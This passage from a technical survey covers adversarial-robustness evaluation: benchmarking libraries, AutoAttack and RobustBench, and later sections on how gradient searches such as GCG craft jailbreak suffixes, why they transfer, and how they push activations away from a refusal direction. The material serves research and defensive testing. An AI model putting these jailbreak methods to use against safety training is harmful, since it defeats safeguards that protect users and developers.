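The 37% is also out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The benchmark's public record of runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes no model later than Claude Sonnet 3.7, and there seems to be no published score for a 2026 model. Newer agents have done well on related work. In *Claudini* (2026), white-box attack algorithms developed by agents for use on language models outperformed more than 30 existing methods, although the agents did much worse without access to the earlier methods' code.

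## Running a standard benchmark and reporting it: CleverHans and its successors

Before designing an attack for a particular defence, a tester usually runs a standard one so that readers can compare the result with others. In 2016 research groups mostly wrote their own attack code. If a model kept 70% accuracy under such an attack, it might have been robust, or the attack might have been weak or its code faulty. Goodfellow, Papernot and their collaborators released CleverHans that year to give everyone the same implementation. They named it after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it, as a warning about models that score well without understanding the task.

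### From two tutorials to version 4

CleverHans 1.0.0 ran on TensorFlow and had four code contributors. It came with two MNIST tutorials, one for FGSM and one for the saliency-map attack. Version 2.1.0 followed in June 2018, according to the *cleverhans dev* mailing list on Google Groups. By then the library also had PGD, momentum, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and SPSA attacks, and the technical report describing it had 25 authors. Several of them, including Carlini and Kurakin, had invented attacks in the library.

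CleverHans 4.0.0, released in July 2021, added full support for PyTorch and JAX and moved to TensorFlow 2. Papernot's group in Toronto now maintains the library, but there is little sign of recent work. In May 2026, DepScope's *cleverhans* page still listed 4.0.0 as the newest version. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, counted 45 open issues and no code changes in the previous year. The developers report testing it only with Python 3.6 and PyTorch 1.7, both several years old. People still download CleverHans about 1,700 times a month. It remains useful for reproducing older results, but AutoAttack is a better starting point for a new evaluation.

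### What the reporting rules leave out

The reporting rules have hardly changed since 2016. Testers should use a numbered release, either the latest or the one used in the publication they are comparing with. They should also name the attack and give every setting that affects it.

The developers illustrate this with a sample sentence that reports the CleverHans version, the attack (FGSM), a max-norm ε of 0.3 and a test accuracy of 71.3%. The accuracy is a placeholder, since it is the same for versions 1.0.0, 2.1.0 and 4.0.0. The sentence also omits the dataset, the pixel scale and the accuracy without an attack, so a reader could not interpret the result from it alone.

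Default settings can also change a result. In CleverHans 2.1.0, the basic iterative method defaults to an ε of 0.3 and ten steps of 0.05, which suit MNIST. If a tester moves to CIFAR-10 and sets ε to 8/255 (about 0.031) but leaves the step size alone, every step is larger than ε, and the search overshoots instead of settling.

If the tester doesn't supply the correct labels, the program pushes each image away from the class the model predicts. This prevents the perturbation from revealing the true label, which can happen when it is computed from that label. But if the model already misclassifies an image, the attack may accidentally correct the prediction. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, and the attack makes it misclassify 50 of those but correctly classify 4 of the other 10. Accuracy on the altered images is 44%, though only 40 images resisted the attack. A tester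 should count an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly both before and after the attack.

Version numbers matter because the attacks change between releases. In their report on CleverHans 2.1.0, Papernot and colleagues set a rule that any bug fix that changes a benchmark result raises the major version number, the first of the three. According to release notes collected by Safety CLI, many attacks became stronger in version 3, and the developers told users not to compare 2.x results with 3.x results. A model could therefore seem less robust when only the library had changed.

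A report should give the full CleverHans version number, not just the first number. Version 3.0.1 fixed bugs in SPSA's stopping threshold and in PGD's ε setting, and either fix could plausibly change a result.

### A missing sign function

The report on version 2.1.0 also shows why testers should check the code as well as the description. The formula it prints for FGSM appears to lack the sign function:

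$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\nabla_x L(x,y)$$

The original formula from Goodfellow and colleagues adds ε times the sign of the gradient. In the four-feature example, the gradient is (−0.30, +0.60, −0.15, −0.45). With ε at 0.2, the printed formula, which omits the sign function, changes the features by (−0.06, +0.12, −0.03, −0.09), and the logit falls only from 0.85 to 0.40. With the sign function, the logit falls to −0.15 and the attack succeeds. Someone who implemented the printed formula would wrongly conclude that this classifier was robust at a budget of 0.2.

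The mistake is probably only in the printed formula. The source code describes FGSM as an attack in the infinity norm, and the momentum attack in the same file does take the sign.

The momentum code divides each gradient by the mean of its absolute values, whereas the published formula divides by their sum. This discrepancy is harmless because, for images of a fixed size, the mean and the sum differ by a constant factor, which does not affect the sign of the running total. To tell a harmless difference from a serious one, a tester can work through a small example by hand and compare the answer with the program's output.

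### AutoAttack

Even when shared code is correct, the person running it chooses the settings, and that person often has a defence to promote. The ensemble defence described earlier, for example, was tested with only ten short steps of PGD. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to remove most of these choices. They ran it on more than 50 published models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

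AutoAttack consists of four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss. This is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If the loss has not risen often enough, it halves the step and returns to the best input found so far.
- APGD with a loss called the difference of logits ratio, aimed at up to nine wrong classes in turn.
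- FAB, which looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary, much as DeepFool does.
- Square Attack, the gradient-free random search mentioned earlier.

The program runs the four attacks in sequence and drops an image once one of them makes the model misclassify it, so the final robust accuracy counts only images that the model classifies correctly under all four.

The second loss is designed for models with very large logits, where cross-entropy goes flat. In its untargeted form it is

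$$L_{\text{DLR}}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here *z* with the subscript *y* is the logit of the correct class, and the denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 3, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/3. Multiplying all three logits by 100 reduces the cross-entropy from 0.17 to almost zero, but this loss stays at −2/3 because the factor cancels. An attacker can therefore use it without finding out how confident the model is.

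An example on RobustBench's page at PyPI, Python's package index, shows the effect on a small scale. A model had 58% robust accuracy against PGD from another library and 54% against the first of AutoAttack's attacks. The 46 images it classified correctly before the attack were 92% of the total, so the test used 50 images and the two results differed by two images.

The last two attacks, FAB and Square Attack, often add nothing. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) ran the full suite on adversarially trained networks and found that neither attack fooled them on any image where APGD had failed. Square Attack is still a useful check for gradient masking.

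AutoAttack can be slow. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, report that it took 5.4 hours to test one large ImageNet model on 1,000 images. They propose a faster score, which compares the structure of an image with that of the model's input gradient. It ranked 14 models in 18 seconds. Across their tests, the score put about 84% of pairs of models in the same order as the attacks did, which is good enough for choosing which models to test properly.

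Researchers also save time by trimming the suite. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and used only a quarter of the CIFAR test images. The resulting scores were about half a point higher than the official ones. The paper discloses this and evaluates the rival models the same way, so its own comparisons are fair, but comparing its figures with scores from the full suite would be misleading.

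### RobustBench and the current figures

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Hein and colleagues started in 2020, ranks models by their robust accuracy. Each entry is tested with AutoAttack at a fixed perturbation budget, and its score falls if anyone finds a stronger attack.

In April 2026, the leading model for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench had 73.71% robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. It is a wide residual network from 2024, trained with an extra 300 million synthetic images. Adversarial training has improved since the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues, which scores 44.04% robust accuracy on the leaderboard, a little below the 45.8% they measured at the time. An ordinary network on the leaderboard has 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and zero robust accuracy.

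The highest published accuracy under attack for ImageNet appears to be 71.0% at 4/255, with 83.9% accuracy on unaltered images. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, achieved this with a billion-parameter model trained on a dataset of more than a billion images. To limit computation, they trained mostly on small images with two-step attacks, then briefly on larger images with three-step attacks. The leaderboard is incomplete, since its top ImageNet entry had only 62.12%. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet figures are not comparable because the ImageNet perturbation budget is half as large.

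Small gaps between models need some caution because scores depend partly on which images are in the test set. The first two CIFAR-10 models are 0.61 points apart, or 61 of the 10,000 test images, but a score near 74% has a margin of error of roughly 0.9 points either way. For ImageNet, RobustBench uses 5,000 images, so a score around 71% has a margin of about 1.3 points.

A robust model's clean accuracy also needs to be compared with an ordinary model's. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, made this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.65% on unaltered images, while the best ordinary model got 99.50%. On ImageNet the same gap was 13 points. Part of the gap comes from differences in design. Over all 98 CIFAR-10 models, the average gap was 12 points against the best ordinary model but 7.6 against an ordinary model of the same or a similar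 design. The second comparison is a better estimate of how much accuracy is lost to robustness, and Bunzel recommends that authors report it routinely.

### Comparing the attacks themselves

AttackBench, which Antonio Emanuele Cinà and colleagues released in 2024, compares attacks on a fixed set of models, whereas RobustBench compares models under a fixed attack. The researchers ran more than 100 attack implementations, in over 800 configurations, on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. They gave every attack the same limit on calls to the model, because an attack can look better just by running longer.

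For each image, the benchmark recorded the smallest successful change found by any attack, then scored each implementation by how close its own results came to those. Very few attacks did consistently well. Some implementations had faults that kept them from finding better solutions, or from running at all. An attack's name is therefore not enough to identify what a tester ran, so a report should also name the library.

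The choice of library depends partly on convenience. *Foolbox Native* (Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt an earlier library called Foolbox to run directly on PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. A tester can give it several budgets at once, which makes it easy to plot accuracy against ε. It is also ageing. Its developers list tests with PyTorch 1.10.1, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Foolbox Native* page. The *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, which IBM first developed, also covers attacks that corrupt the training data, copy a model using its outputs, or infer facts about its training records. It therefore suits a tester who wants to run evasion and membership inference from the same library.

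### What a fixed suite misses

The main objection to AutoAttack is that a fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to an unusual defence. RobustBench's records allow a rough check, because the CIFAR-10 leaderboard lists both the AutoAttack score and the lowest accuracy that anyone has achieved with a valid attack. Four of the 98 models lost more than half a point:

| Model | AutoAttack | Best known attack | What the stronger attack used |
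|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, larger network | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse, smaller network | 72.08% | 68.94% | APGD with BPDA |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Examples transferred from the network it was built on |
| *k*-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | 30 restarts of Square Attack, plus APGD |

All four have an unusual component that interferes, or could interfere, with gradients. MeanSparse, for example, removes small variations in a network's internal features. On AutoAttack scores alone, the larger MeanSparse network would lead the table, and Bunzel, who used those scores, calls it the most robust model. On the same scores, the neural ODE model would rank fifth on CIFAR-10 instead of sixteenth. MeanSparse also lost first place on CIFAR-100, where an adapted attack cut a similar model's accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%, according to RobustBench.

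Other attacks lowered the scores of 12 more models, but by at most 0.37 points. For 11 of those, the original authors got the stronger result by adding a multi-targeted attack, which gained at most 0.13 points. AutoAttack therefore seems close to the best available attack on conventional adversarially trained networks.

This tally probably makes AutoAttack look more reliable than it is. RobustBench generally admits only defences that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and do not run an optimisation for each input, which excludes many of the defences that need an adaptive attack. Some of the other 82 models may also never have faced an adaptive attack. The organisers accept that the suite has limits and, in the project description on Ecosyste.ms, invite adaptive evaluations, partly to stop designers from tuning their defences to AutoAttack.

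The difference matters when comparing defences from separate papers. Carlini's *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* gives the example of one defence that is 90% effective against fixed attacks and another that is 10% effective against adaptive ones. Subtracting one figure from the other would be meaningless because the attacks were not equally strong. AutoAttack is a reasonable minimum test for any deterministic image classifier, and it is often nearly sufficient for models trained with plain adversarial training. If a defence adds another component to the network, the tester should also attack it directly.

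### A model report

The following report is invented. It describes one CIFAR-10 result in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test or find fault with it.

| Line of the report | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Model: WideResNet-28-10, adversarially trained with ten-step PGD. One training run; weights published. | Others can attack the same weights. A second training run might give a slightly different score. |
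| Accuracy without attack: 87.0%. Same design with ordinary training: 96.0%. | Robustness cost nine points of accuracy. |
| Attacker: white-box; any wrong class counts as success. | A targeted or black-box attack would probably succeed less often. |
| Budget: L-infinity, 8/255, with pixels from 0 to 1 and altered images clipped to that range. | The number 8/255 has no clear meaning without the norm and the scale. |
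| Images: all 10,000 test images. An image counts as robust only if the model is right before and after the attack. | The tester did not select easy images, and accidental corrections do not raise the score. |
| Attack: AutoAttack, standard version, with the exact code revision and random seed. No settings changed. | Readers can repeat the run and compare it with RobustBench. |
| Images still correct after each of the four attacks: 5,900; 5,560; 5,560; 5,559. | The gradient-free search broke only one more image, so this test gives little sign of gradient masking. |
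| Further attacks: PGD with the margin loss, 1,000 steps and ten restarts; examples transferred from the ordinary network. Images still correct: 5,551. | A much longer search and a different source of examples broke only eight more images. |
| Check: at a budget of 128/255, no image survives. | A high score at so large a budget would mean the attack was broken. |
| Result: robust accuracy of at most 55.5%, with a sampling margin of about one point either way. | A stronger attack could still lower the figure. The margin covers only the choice of test images. |

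## Applying gradient attacks to language models

An attacker can alter an image by making a pixel slightly brighter, but text has no equivalent small change. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 30,000 to 150,000. It then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Every later step is differentiable, so an attacker with white-box access can compute how the loss would change with each number in the embedding. But a small step along that gradient almost certainly produces a list of numbers that matches no token, so the attacker can't enter it as text.

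An invented sentiment classifier shows the problem. Its input is a favourable film review followed by one spare token that the attacker may choose. Each embedding *e* has two numbers, and with the rest of the review fixed, the logit for "favourable" is

$$z = 0.25 + e_1 + e_2^2$$

The spare token starts at (0.5, 0.5), which gives a logit of 1, and the attacker wants a logit below zero. The gradient there is (1, 1), so the attacker should lower both numbers equally. The vocabulary's three other tokens are A at (−0.2, −1.5), B at (−1.0, 0.4) and C at (−0.3, 0.3).

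Lowering both numbers by 0.1 gives (0.4, 0.4). The nearest token is still the original one, so rounding to a real token undoes the step. Steps between 0.34 and about 1.1 round to C, and larger steps round to A. Only B makes the classifier label the review unfavourable, and no step in the gradient's direction rounds to B.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, faced this problem in an early gradient attack on a text model, a classifier of film reviews. They replaced one word at a time with the dictionary word that moved the embedding most nearly in the direction given by the signs of the gradient, repeating until the label changed. Replacing about 9 of the 71 words in an average review was enough to make the classifier mislabel all 2,000 reviews. But nothing in the procedure preserved a review's meaning, so some of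 the new labels may have been correct for the altered text.

### Ranking swaps and then testing them

A better use of the gradient is to estimate the effect of every possible swap. The attacker describes each position in the text by a one-hot vector *x*, which has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token in use and 0 for the rest. The gradient with respect to this vector has one number for each token. The estimated effect of replacing token *a* with token *b* is the difference between their two numbers:

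$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_b}-\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_a} = (e_b-e_a)\cdot\nabla_e L$$

The table applies this to the example, using the logit in place of the loss, so the attacker looks for the most negative change.

| New token | Embedding | Estimated change | True change | New logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.2, −1.5) | −2.7 | +1.30 | 2.30 |
| B | (−1.0, 0.4) | −1.6 | −1.59 | −0.59 |
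| C | (−0.3, 0.3) | −1.0 | −0.96 | 0.04 |

The estimate is nearly right for B and C, but it ranks A first, and A makes the classifier more confident that the review is favourable. The gradient gives the slope at the original token, and A is far enough from that token for the squared term to outweigh everything else. The attacker should therefore use the estimates to make a shortlist and then run the model on each candidate in it. Testing the top two is enough to find B.

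In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) introduced this estimate for swapping single characters. It scores every possible swap using one forward and one backward pass through the model, whereas an exact search needs a forward pass for each swap. HotFlip keeps several partly altered texts at each stage instead of only the best one, because two swaps may work well together even if neither ranks first alone. They attacked a classifier that sorted news articles into four topics. Changing at most 10% of the characters, the attack made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the articles. People's median accuracy at sorting the altered articles was 85.7%, compared with 87.5% for the originals.

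Swapping whole words is harder to do fairly. Changing "good" to "bad" in a review may flip the classifier's label, but the new label would be correct. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original word, they could make a sentiment classifier mislabel only 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly. Text has no agreed counterpart to the perturbation budget ε, so the tester has to list the permitted edits.

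An attacker can also leave the review unchanged and add a short, meaningless string that works on any review. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reports that adding five tokens cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on favourable reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and adding ten cut it to 0.4%. A reader would notice the string but still understand the review.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which relies more heavily on testing. At each step it uses the one-hot gradient to shortlist tokens for every position in the added string. It then draws a random batch of single swaps from those shortlists, runs the model on each, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss. To flip a sentiment label, the attacker uses the loss for the wrong label. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness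 and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) group GCG with HotFlip because both use gradients to propose token swaps.

### Relaxing tokens to weights

The attacker can also make the problem continuous and return to real tokens at the end. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, gave every position a set of weights π over the whole vocabulary. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The model receives the weighted average of the embeddings:

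$$e(\pi)=\sum_{j=1}^{V}\pi_j\,e(j)$$

Each position in the text has *V* weights, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the attacker can adjust them by ordinary gradient descent. Guo and colleagues added random noise and a temperature that pushes each set of weights towards a single token. They also penalised unnatural text and changes to the original meaning. At the end, they treated the weights as probabilities and sampled real tokens from them.

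The last step can fail. If token B were missing from the example, a mixture of 15% A and 85% C would have the embedding (−0.285, 0.03) and a logit of −0.03, which would fool the classifier, but neither A nor C would do so alone. Guo and colleagues therefore drew samples until the model misclassified one or they reached a limit. On film reviews, the attack reduced the accuracy of GPT-2, an early language model adapted for classification, from 93.8% to 7.6%, and that of another model, BERT, from 93.0% to 3.0%.

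Flipping one of two labels is a fairly easy goal. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) describes a harder test, in which the attack had to make GPT-2 produce one particular rare continuation. For every test case, a brute-force search had already found text that worked, so any failure showed a weakness in the attack.

| Method | Solved with the original number of tokens | Solved with ten times as many |
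|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 100% |
| ARCA, a token-gradient search | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| The relaxation of Guo and colleagues | 3.1% | 9.5% |

A tester who ran only the two gradient methods might have concluded that GPT-2 was robust. GCG appeared a month later and outperformed every earlier method in its paper's comparison, but even a stronger attack can miss solutions.

### What one short string costs

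*The Attacker Moves Second* notes that GCG typically takes 500 steps and tests 512 candidates at each. Producing one short string therefore takes 256,000 model evaluations and 500 gradient computations. The most compute-intensive PGD attack on MNIST described earlier used 2,000 gradient computations per image, on a far smaller network.

Even so, the search covers little of the space. A string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 500,000 possible single swaps, and 512 tests cover roughly 0.1% of them. The number of possible strings is about 10⁴⁷. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls such discrete search extremely inefficient and "close to random search". It also points out that people still find stronger attacks on language models by hand, whereas gradient methods have long beaten people at attacking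 image classifiers.

These attacks take a lot of compute, which tempts evaluators to stop early. Tamber and colleagues attacked models that score text, such as the ones that rank search results, using up to 512 steps with 256 candidates per step. With less compute, the same models looked more robust than they were.

### Do larger models resist better?

Sentiment classification allows a clean comparison of model sizes because even small models do it well and nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) adapted models of many sizes to classify text and attacked them with GCG. They counted only inputs that a model classified correctly before the attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against a model with 7.6 million parameters (adjustable weights) and less than 20% of the time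 against one with about 12 billion.

Other tasks did not follow this pattern. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that involved picking the longer of two words, size made no clear difference. Computation had a more regular effect, and the attacker's success rate rose smoothly as they used more of it. Adversarial training helped, but each time the defender doubled the computation used for it, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling their own. This advantage shrank as the models grew, so Howe and colleagues think it might eventually pass to the defender at larger sizes.

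Most research since 2023 has concerned models trained to refuse harmful requests. An attack succeeds if the model gives a harmful answer instead of refusing. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, measured success rates of 62.6%, 39.9% and 4.0% on models with 0.5, 1 and 20 billion parameters. Size may not be the only cause of the drop, because each model came from a different developer. Tan and colleagues also shortened the search to roughly 20,000 candidates per attack to save computation, and a larger model may need a longer search.

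*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison, based on the number of arithmetic operations each attack needed, in trillions (TFLOPs), instead of the number of attempts. The study tested ten models, and the table shows three sizes of one model, Qwen2.5. The template attack rewrites the request using stock patterns, without computing gradients.

| Parameters | GCG success | Computation for GCG to reach 50% | Template success | Computation for templates to reach 50% |
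|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 20 TFLOPs | 99% | 8 TFLOPs |
| 3 billion | 81% | 174 TFLOPs | 98% | 13 TFLOPs |
| 7 billion | 73% | 400 TFLOPs | 94% | 23 TFLOPs |

GCG needed 20 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest. Much of the increase comes from running a bigger model, since one evaluation of the largest takes about 14 times as much arithmetic. The template attack still needed little compute and almost always worked. An attacker would therefore probably choose templates, and a developer who tested only GCG would overestimate how much size helps a model resist attacks.

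The GCG figures also underestimate what the attack can do, because Ehghaghi and colleagues stopped after ten steps, or about 1,300 candidates, instead of the usual 256,000. A 73% success rate after such a short search is strong evidence that the largest of these models is vulnerable. A low rate under the same limit would be much weaker evidence that a model is robust.

### Deciding whether an attack worked

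A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but judging an attack on a chat model requires deciding whether the answer was harmful. Many early studies searched the answer for stock refusal phrases and counted the attack as a success if they found none, so nonsense, evasive replies and harmless answers also counted as successes. On the smallest model tested by Tan and colleagues, phrase matching gave a success rate of 93.3%, while a language model acting as judge gave 62.6% for the same attack. On the 20-billion-parameter model, phrase matching was useless because the model rarely used the expected phrases when refusing.

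Language-model judges make mistakes too. Rando and colleagues warn that many of them label any answer that is not a refusal as harmful, and that an adversarial string may fool the judge as well as the target. A defence that uses the same judge to block answers can also score perfectly without being safe, because any harmful answer that gets through is one the judge has misclassified as harmless.

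The tester also needs to know how often the model gives harmful answers without any attack. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found that one open model, Koala-7B, did so for 32% of the requests in a standard set (*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*). An attack with a 40% success rate on that model would have raised the rate by only eight percentage points. Meade and colleagues therefore report the increase over the rate without an attack.

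Tasks with a definite right answer avoid most of these difficulties. In Tamber and colleagues' search-ranking tests, an attack succeeds if an irrelevant passage ranks first. Such tests can show whether the attack code works and how large a search it needs, but not whether a chat model will refuse a harmful request.

### The disagreement over transfer

Attacks on closed commercial models often have to rely on transfer from an open one. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, strings computed on two versions of Vicuna, an open chat model, worked for 87.9% of requests on GPT-3.5, 66% on PaLM-2 and 53.6% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude 2. Some of the paper's results count a request as a success if any of several strings works, which gives a higher figure than the average for a single string.

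Meade and colleagues tested the claim on 13 open models and found that transfer was inconsistent. They computed three strings on each group of models used in the original study. The strings did not increase harmful answers on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B or one version of Starling-7B. Strings did not transfer in either direction between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Even strings computed on the larger version raised its rate of harmful answers by only four points on average.

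The two sets of results are compatible. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little to GPT-4. They also used a stricter measure of success and included more models with extensive safety training. Vicuna was trained partly on a larger chat model's answers, which may have made it an unusually good stand-in for GPT-3.5. The original study showed that transfer can happen, but its success rates are poor predictors for other pairs of models. Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG does not reliably find transferable strings, not that none exist.

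Their explanation for the differences between models is less certain. In their tests, models trained on people's preferences between answers resisted GCG much better than models trained only to imitate good answers. Ehghaghi and colleagues found the reverse in successive versions of Tulu 3, where GCG succeeded 31% of the time after imitation training and 52% after preference training was added. So the type of training alone does not predict robustness.

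Ehghaghi and colleagues also measured transfer to Qwen3-8B, where strings found by a search on another model succeeded 15% of the time. Transfer success rose over the first few steps of the search and then levelled off, so searching longer did not help. They name one source model in their methods and a different one in their results, so the 15% figure is hard to interpret.

### Properties that go with transfer

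In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for what successful strings have in common. On each of four models, they used GCG to compute 100 strings for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried every string on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 trials per model.

Their analysis uses the refusal direction, which earlier researchers had found inside chat models. To compute it, a researcher records the model's internal activations (the numbers in one of its layers) on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful average. Activations that lie further along this direction make a refusal more likely. Three measurements follow from it:

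- Refusal connectivity is how far along the refusal direction the request lies before the attacker adds anything.
- Suffix push is how far the added string moves the activations back along that direction.
- Orthogonal shift is how far the string moves them in all other directions.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers and the refusal direction is (1, 0). If a string moves a request from (3, 1) to (1, 2), the connectivity is 3, the push is 2 and the orthogonal shift is 1.

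Push was the most consistent predictor of success. With the other properties at their averages, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on a Qwen2.5 model and by about 3 on Llama 3.2. Requests with high connectivity were harder to attack on three of the four models. Orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, positive on two models and negative on the other two. Similarity of meaning between the original request and the new one predicted very little, so knowing that a string worked on one topic doesn't help much in predicting where else it will work.

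To test whether push causes success or only correlates with it, Ball and colleagues changed the search to favour push. On Llama 3.2, the success rate across all pairs of strings and requests rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, but it fell below 1.4% when the search favoured push too strongly. This supports a causal role, though the gain is small and comes from picking the best of several settings.

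The evidence on transfer between models is more limited. Qwen2.5 was easier to attack, and strings from Llama 3.2 worked better on it than its strings did on Llama 3.2. Push predicted success when strings from Llama 3.2 were used on Qwen2.5, but there were too few successes in the other direction to identify any pattern. Testers need the target's activations to measure push, so they can use it to help explain transfer but not to predict success on a closed model.

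### Judging a claim of robustness

The adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve language-model defences tested, although most of the defences' original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* still describes gradient-based attacks as unreliable on text and generally recommends other methods, but the agent-designed attacks in *Claudini* have since outperformed the published ones.

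A low success rate for standard GCG is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust. Before accepting such a result, readers should look for a test in which the same attack code finds a solution the tester already knew existed. They should also look for a plot of success against computation, showing whether success had levelled off when the search ended.

An attack that fails on all of 100 randomly chosen requests could still have a true success rate of about 3%. Separate runs on the same request can also give different results, because GCG chooses its candidates partly at random. If each run has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 independent runs succeeds 64% of the time. A report should therefore give both the average success rate over runs and the share of requests on which any run succeeded.

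Testing a defence against only one kind of attack can also be misleading. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a version that had received extra safety training. The extra training cut the success rate from 98% to 75% for an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, but raised it from 36% to 67% for GCG. The training could therefore look helpful or harmful, depending on which attack a developer reported.

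## Applying gradient attacks to models that take images and text

Many language models now accept a picture along with a question. These vision-language models usually have three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into embeddings, a projector converts those into the form of token embeddings, and a language model reads them together with the question and writes an answer. All three parts are differentiable, and pixels, unlike text, can change in small steps. An attacker who has the weights can therefore compute how each pixel affects the answer and run projected gradient descent on the pixels, as on an image classifier.

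The loss is the cross-entropy added up over the tokens of a reference answer *y*:

$$L(x)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,x,\,q)$$

Here *x* is the picture, *q* is the question, and *y* with the subscript <*t* stands for the answer's earlier tokens. The attacker supplies the reference answer and computes only the probability of each of its tokens, so the model doesn't have to pick discrete tokens, which would interrupt the gradient. If the answer is "a dog" and its two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is 0.33. An untargeted attack raises this loss, while a targeted attack replaces *y* with the attacker's chosen answer and lowers the loss.

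### What the attacker can aim at

Many vision-language models take their vision encoder from CLIP, a published pair of image and text encoders trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. An attacker can therefore change a picture so that its embedding moves away from the original embedding, or from the caption's, without using the language model.

| Target of the attack | Weights the attacker needs | What else the attacker needs |
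|---|---|---|
| The picture's embedding | Vision encoder | Nothing, or a second picture to imitate |
| The match between picture and caption | Vision encoder and its paired text encoder | A caption of the picture |
| The whole answer | All three parts of the model | The question and a reference answer |

Attacking the embedding takes much less computation than attacking through the full model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) reports attacks on four open models in which the vision encoder held only 1.6% to 18% of the parameters. On one of them, Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder attack took about 100 seconds per image, while an attack through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without success.

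The embedding attack maximises the squared distance between the new embedding and the original one. For the unaltered image, that distance is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero. Zini and colleagues therefore add random noise, about a millionth of the pixel range, before the first step.

### Changing a description through the encoder

Zini and colleagues ran 50 steps of the iterated sign method on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and asked each model to describe the result in one sentence. An untargeted attack succeeded if the description no longer matched the original one. For targeted attacks, they randomly paired each picture with another and tried to make the model describe the second picture. The table gives the success rates at the smallest and largest of their three L-infinity budgets, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

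| Model | Untargeted, 0.05 | Untargeted, 0.20 | Targeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 97.5% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 99.4% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

These budgets are large. A budget of 0.05 is about 13 brightness levels out of 255, and 0.20 is 51 levels, which people would probably notice.

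Zini and colleagues' results on Phi-3.5-Vision seem to reflect a failed attack rather than the high robustness to targeted attacks that they claim. Quadrupling the budget did not raise the success rate, which is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. Fifty steps may also be too few. The procedure printed in Zini and colleagues' paper subtracts the gradient instead of its sign, the same omission as in the CleverHans report, so anyone repeating the work should check the code.

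### Attacking the whole answer

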